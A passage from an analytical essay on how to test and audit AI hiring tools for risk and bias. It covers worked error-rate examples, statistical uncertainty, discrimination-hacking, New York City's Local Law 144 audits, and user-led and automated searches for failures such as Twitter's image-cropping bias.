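In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 experts to estimate the risk of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The nine who took part gave very different estimates. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities when the AI was more capable. The researchers also had a language model play the part of five experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were sometimes 70% lower. The human and model estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold, because multiplying estimates compounds the differences between them. If two people differ by a factor of two on each of four quantities,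 always in the same direction, their totals differ by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

More experts would help, but participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few people understand both AI development and a particular field of harm. There was strong interest in testing simulated experts as a substitute, though some participants worried about the lack of evidence for them.

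Sometimes it is better to give no number. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) ranks evidence of harm in four descending tiers: direct measurement, indirect measures, expert judgement and abstention. Assessors abstain if the experts can't agree or if the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. This limit is generous, but it stops assessors from entering a pure guess in the ranked list as if it were an estimate.

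Test results are easier to use in a risk assessment for hiring than for hacking, because testers can count wrongful rejections directly and there are few steps between a rejection and a lost job. Experts still have to judge how severe the harm is, but they don't have to guess from a hacking puzzle what criminals would do.

### A worked revision

In this invented example, an employer expects 8,000 applicants in a year, including 2,000 qualified people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Human screeners miss 15% of the qualified people in group A and 20% of those in group B. The assessors assume that the ranking tool will miss 10% in each group. Testers then run the tool on labelled résumés, and it misses 90 of 1,000 qualified people in group A (9%) and 36 of 150 in group B (24%).

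| Qualified people missed per year | Human screeners | Tool, as assumed | Tool, as tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 200 | 180 |
| Group B | 200 | 100 | 240 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 420 |

Before the tests, the tool seemed good for everyone. The tests still suggest it would reduce total misses, from 500 to 420, but group A gets all the benefit. Group B's misses rise from 200 to 240. Although only a third of the qualified applicants belong to group B, its share of the misses rises from 40% to 57%.

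To see the effect on the ranking, suppose the assessors rate the severity of a wrongful rejection as 3 and that of a data leak as 4. They estimate a 2% chance of a leak that exposes all 8,000 applicants, so the expected number of people exposed is 160.

| Risk | Expected harm before the tests | Expected harm after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 640 | 640 |
| Wrongful rejection, group A | 600 | 540 |
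| Wrongful rejection, group B | 300 | 720 |

Wrongful rejection in group B moves from last place to first. The assessors can see this only because they listed the groups separately. If they had treated wrongful rejection as one risk, its expected harm would have risen from 900 to 1,260. It would have stayed at the top of the list, and they could not have seen from the list that most of the problem was now in group B.

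The tool does less harm than human screeners in group A, so its misses there are no reason to go back to human screening. In group B it seems to do more harm than they do. Hasan and colleagues would count that increase as significant even though total harm falls, as in their driverless-car example.

The new ranking is less certain than it looks. With 36 misses in 150 cases, the 95% confidence interval for group B runs from about 17% to 31%, or from 170 to 310 people a year. Clearly, the assumed 10% was too low and the tool does worse for group B than for group A. But the interval includes the human screeners' 20% miss rate. A tool with that same rate would miss 36 or more people out of 150 about 13% of the time, so the test doesn't establish that group B would be worse off. The fall in the total is better supported, because its interval runs from about 343 to 497. These comparisons treat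 the human screeners' error rates as exact, which they wouldn't be.

At the low end of group B's interval, the expected harm is 510 and the risk drops back to third place. At the high end, it is 930 and the risk is far ahead of the others. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes choosing which limit to use as a choice between caution and economy. Using the upper limit deliberately overestimates the risk, while using the lower limit avoids burdens that may be unnecessary. Either can be reasonable, but the assessor should choose before the results arrive, because afterwards the client will know which choice it prefers.

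Testers of hiring tools often leave this uncertainty out. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed the measures researchers commonly use. Only one of 21 measures could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the results came without any estimate of how much they might vary. Variation matters even when the average is known. Suppose a tool's impact ratio averages 0.85 across many jobs and follows a bell curve. The ratio falls below four-fifths for about 16% of jobs if the standard deviation is 0.05, and for about 31% if it is 0.10.

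Wilson and colleagues also recommend that assessors label the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, moderate or weak. In the worked example, the false negative rates come from tests, but the 2% chance of a leak is a guess. Labels would show readers that the leak's place in the ranking is the least reliable.

The assessors also have to decide whether to discard their original 10%. If it was only a guess, they should. If it came from experience with similar tools, they can combine it with the new result:

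revised rate = (earlier misses + new misses) / (earlier cases + new cases)

If they count the earlier experience as 50 test cases with 5 misses, the revised rate is 41 out of 200, or 20.5%. Group B's expected harm is then 615, just below the data leak's 640. The weight they give to their old belief therefore determines which risk ranks first, and they should also set that weight before the test. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests updating the probability that a failure leads to harm in a similar way. An organisation would start from the usual rate in its field and adjust it as its own incidents accumulate.

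That probability could change the ranking as much as the bias test did. The figures so far assume that every miss by the tool is final. If recruiters looked through the rejected résumés and reinstated 30% of the qualified people in group B, 168 would still lose their chance, fewer than the 200 whom human screeners miss. The expected harm would be 504, and the risk would rank last again. An assessor who learns of a 24% false negative rate should find out what recruiters do with rejected applicants before telling the vendor what to fix first.

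### What a clean result shows

If testers run 100 independent trials and the tool makes no errors, they still can't rule out a true error rate of about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is about 3%. At that rate, the tool would make errors on about 30 of every 1,000 qualified applicants. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 divided by the number of error-free trials, so testers need about 300 such trials to lower it to 1% and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

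The trials also have to be independent. If testers make 100 résumés by putting ten different names on each of ten originals, and the tool's errors depend mostly on the rest of the résumé, they have closer to ten independent trials than 100, and the limit is then about 26%.

When tests find no failures, entering the upper limit for the likelihood keeps a severe harm on the risk list until there is enough evidence to lower that limit. Entering zero would make the expected harm zero, however severe the harm, and the risk would disappear from the list.

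This matters most for harms that are rare in each use of a system but add up over many uses. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* distinguishes the chance that one interaction causes harm from the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year. If a tool reveals an applicant's medical history to the employer once in 10,000 applications, a test of 100 applications will find no leaks 99% of the time. Over 8,000 applications, the chance of at least one leak is about 55%.

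A test that finds no difference between groups has the same limits. If the tool had missed 10% of each group, with 15 misses in group B's 150 cases, the 95% confidence interval for group B would run from about 5% to 15%. The tool's true miss rate for group B could still be 1.5 times the rate measured in the test.

Clean trials, however many, are evidence only about the harms they cover. A perfect result on the bias test would leave the data leak's expected harm at 640. A clean result also may not hold under other conditions, as Karvonen and Marks found when they made their instructions more realistic.

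Some frameworks assume the worst about untested risks. Huang and colleagues count an undocumented defence as absent. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) gives every failure mode, meaning a way that an AI benchmark can mislead its users, a starting likelihood of 1.0. The benchmark's makers can improve their score only by taking steps to reduce the likelihood or severity. Assuming the worst gives developers a reason to produce evidence, but it ranks risks poorly. If every untested risk has a likelihood of 1.0, severity alone determines their order, and a far-fetched disaster ranks above a common but less severe injustice. A wide likelihood range labelled "weak knowledge" is more informative in a ranked list.

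Clean results also go out of date. Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and the components it depends on. If the vendor replaces the part of the tool that reads résumés, the bias test is no longer valid, but a test of how the company stores personal data may still be.

### Fixing and reopening the test plan

Hasan and colleagues keep the scope fixed once the client has agreed to it, which gives the testers some independence. They also discuss, approve and fix the dataset before testing, and can change it later only by repeating the discussion and documenting it. They would prefer to have different people choose the data and run the tests, but their team is too small.

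The worked example shows what the rule protects against. The tool missed 36 of the 150 qualified people in group B, or 24%. Suppose the vendor persuades the testers to remove 8 of the 36 as unqualified. The miss rate falls to 28 out of 142, or 19.7%, just below the human screeners' rate of 20%. The vendor may be right about all 8. But nobody checked the labels of the 114 people whom the tool passed, and checking only the misses can lower the miss rate but not raise it.

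A strict freeze limits what testers can do with unexpected results. Suppose the testers review the 36 misses and notice that 20 are people with career breaks. The sample of 150 included 40 people with career breaks, so the tool missed half of that group, compared with 16 of the other 110, or about 15%. The test plan didn't cover career breaks, so under the freeze the testers could mention the pattern to the client but couldn't investigate it as part of the same assessment.

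One solution is a documented amendment, in which the testers record what they noticed, which comparison they want to add and who approved it. They run the comparison on the data they already have, report the planned results first and mark the addition as unplanned. This takes little time or money, and the record helps outsiders judge whether the vendor influenced the change. Huang and colleagues similarly log the reason for each change to their rating rules, and every report identifies which version of the rules it used.

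Testers can't confirm a pattern with the same data that suggested it. If they look at 14 independent characteristics that have no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of appearing significant, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Even when an effect is real, the estimate of its size is likely to be too high, because testers are more likely to notice an effect when the estimate happens to be large.

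The alternative is a second round of tests on fresh data. The testers might collect 200 new résumés from qualified people with career breaks and write down the measure and the threshold before running the tool. If the tool again misses half of them, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and the interval narrows from about 35–65% to about 43–57%. If it misses 15%, the original pattern was mostly luck. A second round adds cost and delay, and if the vendor has updated the tool since the first round, the testers will be testing a different product.

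An amendment is enough to add a new risk to the list in a provisional place and to justify a simple precaution, such as having a recruiter read every rejected résumé with a career break. It isn't enough to support a public claim that the tool does or doesn't treat these applicants fairly. Fresh data therefore matter more in an audit than in a second-party assessment. An audit's readers weren't present when the client and the testers discussed the change, while the client in a second-party assessment mainly wants to find out what is wrong.

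Much of the conflict goes away if the plan specifies in advance when to reopen it. It could require the testers to read every miss in any group for which the tool does worse than human screeners, and to hold back part of the data to check whatever they find. At the same 24% false negative rate, holding back 50 of group B's 150 résumés would widen the interval only slightly, from about 17–31% to about 16–32%. But only about 13 of those 50 people would have a career break, which is too few to confirm anything except a very large effect. The testers would still have to collect new data for groups this small.

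## The case for one prescribed test for every system

When a risk assessment guides the tests, people paid by the vendor choose the groups, data and measures, and decide whether to revisit the test plan. Supporters of prescribed tests want lawmakers or standards bodies to make most of these decisions once, for everyone.

### What a fixed test makes possible

A fixed test lets outsiders compare tools. If one vendor reports false negative rates for women returning from career breaks and another reports impact ratios for Black applicants, an employer can't tell which product treats people better. If both report impact ratios for the same groups, the employer can see that one has a ratio of 0.70 for Black women and the other 0.95, and ask whether the gap comes from the tools or from differences between their applicants.

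Other people can also repeat the test. An impact ratio takes only counting and division, so two auditors with the same data should get the same number. Risk ratings are less repeatable, as the disagreements between Huang and colleagues' two assessors showed.

The impact ratio is also cheap to calculate, because the tester doesn't need to know who was qualified. Software can compute it from the tool's outputs and a record of each applicant's sex and race. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes such a program and claims that it costs a fraction of what a manual audit does. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for the company that sells the program and give no prices, but the claim is plausible for such simple arithmetic. A lawmaker can reasonably require a cheap test of every employer, including small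 ones that couldn't afford weeks of interviews.

Finally, a fixed test makes it harder for auditors to win clients by being lenient. Lam and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", a finance term for looking around until an auditor gives a favourable opinion. They write from experience as auditors that little stops their competitors from trying to win clients by making audits as easy to pass as possible. If a law fixes the measure and the groups, no auditor can win a client by suggesting easier ones.

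### Discrimination-hacking

The more choices a firm has about how to test a system, the easier it is to make an unfair system look fair. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to do this. A firm can add or remove protected attributes until the remaining comparisons look acceptable, or it can calculate many measures and publish only the good results. In the "culture fit" example from New York City's rule, a vendor that could choose its own groups might report the ratio of 0.82 by sex and leave out the 0.33 for Asian women.

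*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes a subtler version, in which a developer compares many models and picks the one that looks fairest on a particular sample. Part of that apparent fairness is luck, so the model may be much less fair to the people who later encounter it. A developer can do this by accident as well as on purpose. The name, short for discrimination-hacking, comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report one that happens to be statistically significant.

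Their first experiment used mortgage data from Boston. They trained four standard types of statistical model to keep the selection rates of men and women close. They did this ten times, each time splitting the data at random into training and test sets. The table shows the gap between the two selection rates in percentage points.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the division where logistic regression did best |
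|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was the least fair model type on average, with a gap about twice as large as the others'. But a developer who reported only the one division could present it as the fairest. Its accuracy on that division was 92.6%, close to that of the other models, so the result wouldn't look suspicious.

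In the second experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models on data from Boston's county and then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The random forest had the smallest gap in the county, at 1.0 points, but in the rural area its gap was 5.9, larger than the support vector machine's 2.7. A vendor with customers across the country could therefore get a good result by testing where its tool does best.

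According to *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), there are almost always several models that predict equally well, and they can affect groups differently. The paper argues that firms should therefore have a duty to look for a less discriminatory one. But a firm that only wants a good test result can also take advantage of having several models to choose from.

These findings support prescribed tests only in part. A vendor with four measures, three datasets and five versions of its model has 60 results to choose from, and prescribing the measure still leaves 15. Both experiments used a single measure and the same two groups, and the least fair model could still look like the fairest. Black, Gillis and Hall propose mostly procedural remedies. They want developers to register their planned fairness tests in advance, document every analysis they run and give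 customers an easy way to test the system on their own data. They base this partly on US discrimination law, which has long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity isn't just due to chance or to one way of measuring it. In their view, a firm that claims its model is fair should face the same scrutiny.

### What Local Law 144 prescribes

The best-known prescribed test for hiring tools is the bias audit required by New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021). The law bars employers and employment agencies from screening applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer is legally responsible even if the vendor arranges the audit.

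The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rule for applying the law, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), counts a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If recruiters give equal weight to the tool's ranking and their own reading of the résumé, the employer doesn't need an audit. The rule also defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, which leaves out people a recruiter finds by searching a database.

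If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the rates at which people score above the median. For a tool that sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor calculates the rates for each type. The auditor then calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic men and Black women. The results must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

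Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish this option because it can leave out the people most vulnerable to bias. In the census figures they use, 6 of the rule's 14 combined groups each make up less than 2% of New Yorkers. These are Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial women and men, about 250,000 people in all. However, the auditor must justify each omission and report the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. Anyone can then calculate the missing ratio by dividing that rate by the highest published rate.

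A bigger problem with the option is that a percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to measure. In a dataset of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable ratio. Among the 168 applicants in the "culture fit" example, a group of four is above 2% and must be included. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* notes that the rule's example tables include groups as small as four, and advises caution about their ratios.

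The data should come from real use of the tool, and several employers can pool theirs. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on pooled data only if it contributes its own, but an employer new to the tool can rely on other employers' data. The auditor can use test data, such as invented résumés, only if there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit.

Pooling makes the ratios more precise and helps small employers comply, but it can hide a bad result. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool passes 50 men and 50 women at nine of the employers, but 50 men and 25 women at the tenth, perhaps because that employer uses different settings. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.5, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 0.95.

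The rule also doesn't specify where or when employers should have collected the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the applicants in some published audits weren't from New York, based on the mix of groups. They recommend using only local data from the past 12 months. That would also make discrimination-hacking harder, because a vendor couldn't pick data from the city or year in which its tool did best.

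### Publication without a pass mark

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the impact ratios. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the rule doesn't require the employer to provide one.

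A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and each later one carries a fine of $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days would owe at most $44,000 for the missing audit.

Neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum impact ratio, although Galdon Clavell and González Sendino write that the law relies on an "80/20 rule" that nobody enforces. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. As Lam and colleagues point out, a tool doesn't have to pass its audit for the employer to comply, and the rule doesn't require anyone to reduce the bias an audit finds.

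A threshold of 0.8 could ban even a screen that makes no errors, which is a good argument against an automatic pass mark. But without any threshold, applicants have to interpret the numbers themselves, and they usually know the least about how the tool works.

Applicants may get some help from other laws. Local Law 144 preserves their right to sue, and a published ratio could support a claim. Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026) reports that New York State has amended its human rights law to explicitly prohibit seemingly neutral employment practices that have a discriminatory impact, regardless of the employer's intent. State claims therefore remain available whatever happens to the EEOC's guidelines. The city's test doesn't depend on those guidelines either, because the city wrote the impact ratio into its own rule. But the city took the test's racial and ethnic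 groups from the federal EEO-1 reporting form, so a change to that form could affect the test.

The city seems not to have changed the test so far. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the same main duties in August 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm's guide to the agency that enforces the law, lists no change to Local Law 144 among the bills and rules pending in November. WilmerHale does expect more aggressive enforcement, since the agency has a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

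### Adding a check on the firm's risk assessment

Lam and colleagues keep the prescribed statistics but don't think they are enough on their own. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks a system against public criteria derived from a law or standard. They wrote 14 criteria for Local Law 144.

Eight of the criteria cover the statistics. The firm must justify its choice of data, define what counts as being selected, and list any customer-adjustable settings that affect the outcome. It must report how uncertain the ratios are and, for selection rates, whether the differences are statistically significant. If a group's ratio is below 0.8, the firm must explain why.

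Three more criteria require a person or committee in the firm to be accountable for the risk of disparate impact. The firm has to define their duties and show that they carried out those duties before the audit began. They must also have real influence over changes to the product, since otherwise they could do little about a bias they found.

The last three criteria concern the risk assessment. The firm must have completed one within the past year and identified risks of bias at every stage of the tool's development and use. It must rate those risks on scales such as severity and likelihood, from the viewpoints of several affected groups, and explain its ratings.

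This is a compromise between prescribed and risk-led testing. Every firm has to assess its bias risks, but no rule specifies what it must find. The auditor then checks whether the firm's statistics take account of what it found, for example that recruiters rarely look past the first page of results. Lam and colleagues consider the extra criteria necessary for judging whether those statistics are reliable and well informed. That seems right for the choice of data and measure, which an auditor can't evaluate without knowing how people use the tool. It is less obvious that a named committee makes an impact ratio more reliable.

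The compromise brings back some of the discretion that a fixed test removes, since the auditor has to decide whether a risk assessment was rigorous enough. Competition is a more serious problem, because Local Law 144 requires only the statistics, and a rival auditor can drop the other six criteria to offer a quicker and easier audit. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this pressure. A legislature could remove it by making the extra criteria compulsory. Lam and colleagues had used their criteria in paid audits since 2022, but they don't report whether the extra ones led any firm to find or fix a bias that the statistics had missed.

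### Direct testing and verification

An auditor can apply such criteria by testing directly or by verifying the firm's own tests. In direct testing, the auditor gets access to the model and runs the tests or, for a risk assessment, interviews the people affected. In verification, the firm does this work and submits the evidence. The auditor reads it, asks for missing documents, interviews staff and may watch them repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a decision on each criterion and an overall result.

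An auditor who watches a vendor repeat its calculation can catch a mistake or an invented figure, but can't tell whether the vendor tried ten datasets and submitted the best result, because the same data will give the same result again. To catch that, the auditor needs a record of every analysis the vendor ran, or fresh data that the vendor didn't choose. Fresh data is easier to use when the auditor has access to the model and can test it directly. The auditor could also change the names on résumés or add career breaks to look for problems that the vendor never investigated.

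Direct testing is weaker if the vendor supplies the data. In one example in AGORA's copy of the rule, a vendor gives the auditor past selection results from several employers, and the auditor calculates the ratios. The calculation is independent, but the auditor doesn't need to run the tool and may not notice if the vendor has left out some applicants.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators should examine a small random sample of audited systems in depth, running each system with its developers and auditors to check the data. If a regulator examined 5% of systems each year, it would have about a 23% chance of examining any given vendor at least once in five years. Such checks could deter false reporting if penalties were high enough, and most audits would stay cheap.

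### The judgement inside a fixed measure

People who favour risk-led testing reply that prescribing a measure also involves a judgement of risk, which the rule-maker makes once for every tool and every job. New York City requires ratios for sex and race, which gives them priority over age and disability. It bases those ratios on selection rates, which ignore who was qualified, so a tool for hiring surgeons gets the same test as one for hiring warehouse workers. For tools that give scores, it uses the median as the cutoff, even if recruiters interview only the top 5%.

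Cost may have influenced the choice of the impact ratio more than harm did. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino find the choice understandable because the ratio can be calculated without labels for who was qualified, but they ask what the law is meant to achieve. The ratio works if the aim is proportional outcomes, but testing for equal treatment of individuals takes paired résumés, which the rule doesn't require.

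A rule-maker who prescribes the wrong measure also does more damage than an assessor who picks it for a single audit, because every audit must then use it. Software can spread the mistake further. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) criticises popular fairness toolkits for coding the four-fifths rule without its legal nuances. A developer who uses such a toolkit may take a ratio of 0.81 as proof that a system is lawful.

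Still, the rule-maker makes its judgement of risk in public. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published drafts of its rule in September and December 2022, held a public hearing in January 2023, and adopted the final version in April. The 2% option was added late, and its critics can still campaign against it. Applicants can't take part in a private discussion between a vendor and its assessors, and usually don't know that it happened.

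A prescribed test can also be a minimum. Local Law 144 requires the impact ratios, but an auditor can add false negative rates or a separate analysis of career breaks if a risk assessment shows a need for them. But few employers will pay for an extra test that might reveal a problem if their competitors don't have to run it.

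## The case for testing widely before ranking the risks

Tests prescribed by law and tests chosen through a risk assessment can both miss harms that the lawmakers or assessors did not anticipate. Supporters of open-ended testing therefore want to search widely for failures first and rank the risks afterwards. Some would ask the system's users to do the searching, and others would automate it.

### Why users find failures that auditors miss

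*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos et al., 2021) describes how ordinary people investigate the systems they use from day to day. Typically, one person notices something odd and posts it, others try to reproduce it, and together they work out what might be causing it. For example, small business owners on Yelp worked together to check whether its review filter was biased against firms that didn't advertise there, which they could do without understanding the algorithm.

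Formal audits miss such problems for several reasons. Auditors may lack the background to recognise a harm. Some failures appear only when people use a system in ways that nobody planned for, and the ways people use it change after the audit. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

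Outside researchers can also search for problems without the firm's help. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They built a new set of faces, balanced by gender and skin type. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In two existing benchmark datasets, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a good average score on either could hide the problem. If darker-skinned women made up 7% of a benchmark, an error rate of 34.7% among them would add only 2.4 percentage points to the overall rate.

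Auditors have few tools for discovering harms. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, classified 390 audit tools and found 43 for this purpose, compared with 184 for setting and managing standards and 116 for measuring performance. They also interviewed 35 people who do audits or build audit tools. Many wanted to involve the people a system affects, because this helps auditors anticipate a wider range of harms, but they didn't always have the means.

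### Twitter's cropping algorithm

In 2020, Twitter cropped photo previews using a model that predicts where people look first. *Twitter apologises for its 'racist' image cropping algorithm*, in The Irish Times, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had tested the model before release and found no evidence of racial or gender bias. Users then noticed that it seemed to prefer white faces. One found that it consistently cropped Barack Obama out of a picture that also showed Senator Mitch McConnell. Another ran 92 trials with pairs of faces, enough to estimate a preference to within about 10 percentage points.

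Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, followed up with a much larger test from inside the company. They joined photographs of two celebrities from different groups, recorded which person the model selected, and repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. The model selected women more often than men and, by a smaller margin, White people more often than Black people. It selected White women over Black men 63.5% of the time, equivalent to an impact ratio of 0.57.

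Users had also complained that the crops focused on women's bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of each gender and found that the crop missed the head in at most three pictures per set, usually because of a jersey number or a badge. The check was small, but it suggests that this complaint was mistaken, unlike the one about race.

Twitter had already considered race and gender, so its original tests had missed a risk it knew about. Outsiders identified new risks in the summer of 2021, when Twitter's *algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) gave them one week to find further harms and offered prizes for doing so. They found that the model rarely picked out people with white hair, preferred emojis with lighter skin, and treated English and Arabic script in memes differently. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the entries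 covered groups that its earlier work had not, such as older people, people with disabilities and religious groups.

Twitter said it would use the contest's scoring rubric in its own risk assessments. Supporters of open-ended testing recommend this order, with wide testing first and risk assessment after. However, the contest can't show that the new findings would have changed a decision about the product, because Twitter had begun to phase out automatic cropping in May.

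### The limits of searches by users

Users don't necessarily search well without guidance. In a pilot study for *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang et al., 2025), researchers asked 11 people to look for harmful biases in an image generator. They found more when they thought about places they had lived or jobs and hobbies they knew, but most did this only after the researchers told them to.

Choosing the users also requires a view about who is at risk. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. The practitioners found it hard to recruit users with the relevant experience, and to guide them without passing on the team's blind spots. They also worried about majority votes. If 5 of 100 testers use wheelchairs and only they notice a problem,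 they will be outvoted 95 to 5.

Trust can make users less watchful. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 21 people examined two search engines. The participants raised many concerns about how rankings affect people, but they missed some manipulation that the researchers had planted because they trusted the more capable engine. Recruiters may have the same problem with a tool whose top candidates usually look good.

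AI agents can help people test more widely, but they also influence what people find. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people test a shopping assistant with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With their help, people tried a wider range of ways to make the assistant fail, and the average success rate of these attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the agents' suggestions also steered what people tried next, and people often accepted the agents' verdicts with little change.

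Job applicants are particularly poorly placed to audit a hiring tool. A Twitter user could post the same photograph twice and compare the results, but an applicant usually sees only one rejection. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting individual reports to reveal patterns. If 200 rejected applicants with career breaks complained about the same tool, a tester would have good reason to investigate. The tester still couldn't calculate the rejection rate from the complaints without knowing how many applicants with career breaks the tool had passed. People can also report only what they notice. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) warns that existing audits, including those by users, can miss harms that arise from how people interact with personalised tools.

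### A wide search of everyday decisions

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, combined an automated search with the public's judgement to study AI agents, which are programs that make decisions and carry out tasks for people. They started from the American Time Use Survey's catalogue of daily activities rather than a list of high-risk uses. They paired each of 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, which gave 804 pairings.

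For each pairing, the language model GPT-5.4 wrote a short situation with two reasonable actions. The text was not supposed to hint at which social dimension was under test. The model then invented 20 personas for each group, with names, backgrounds and preferences, and chose an action as each of them. The researchers measured the disparity as follows:

disparity = highest group's share choosing an action − lowest group's share choosing it

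In one situation, a person waiting for a job interview can join the other applicants' conversation or sit apart. Of the 20 Pacific Islander personas, 13 joined, while none of the White or Asian personas did, a disparity of 0.65.

If a situation produced no significant disparity, GPT-5.4 could write another after receiving the result, for up to three attempts in total. Two researchers then removed situations that revealed the social dimension or didn't make sense. The remaining 506 cases covered all 17 of the survey's main categories.

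Some patterns appeared in many unrelated situations. Very conservative personas tended to prefer paper to digital options, and non-binary personas tended to choose privacy. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. Alexander and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps making such assumptions could leave its user with fewer records for a refund or an appeal. This is a good argument for searching widely, because few assessors would list any one of these choices as a risk.

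But the study used invented personas, so it observed no harm to real people. It also told the model each persona's race, gender identity or ideology, whereas a real agent may have to infer these and will often know much more about its user. The 506 cases from 804 pairings do not show how common bias is, because the procedure kept rewriting situations to find a disparity.

Alexander and colleagues also ran 306 of the cases on two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The groups came out in a similar order in 93% and 94% of the cases. But both models used the same personas, and GPT-5.4 had been instructed to describe how each persona approaches the choice. The agreement may therefore come mainly from the models responding to the same descriptions in the same way.

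### Which disparities people wanted reviewed

The researchers then showed 500 US adults pairs of the 306 cases and asked which case in each pair should have priority for a bias review. The participants made 8,010 choices and barely agreed with one another. When several people saw the same pair, they picked the same case 52.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers used a statistical model to turn the choices into scores, 36 cases still had clearly higher priority and 34 had clearly lower priority. Randomly shuffled choices gave only 17 such cases on average.

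| Choice the personas faced | Social dimension | Disparity | Priority out of 306 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a conversation before a job interview, or sit apart | Race | 0.65 | 1 |
| Book a clinic by app, or call one | Race | 0.90 | 12 |
| Speak to a stranger at the door, or set off a siren | Gender identity | 0.65 | 29 |
| Use a shared digital reminder system, or a paper planner | Political ideology | 1.00 | 80 |
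| Visit the tent at a fishing tournament, or go to the dock | Race | 0.65 | 278 |
| Read the last page of a bedtime book, or turn out the light | Political ideology | 0.45 | 306 |

Three of these cases have the same disparity but rank 1st, 29th and 278th. Across all 306 cases, larger disparities received higher priority only for political ideology. Even there the correlation was 0.26, so the size of the disparity accounted for about 7% of the variation in priority. For race and gender identity, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.06.

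Other features mattered more:

- **Unanimity.** Cases in which every persona in a group made the same choice scored 0.36 higher, after adjusting for the size of the disparity and other features. If this is on the usual scale for such models, people would choose a unanimous case over an otherwise similar one about 59% of the time.
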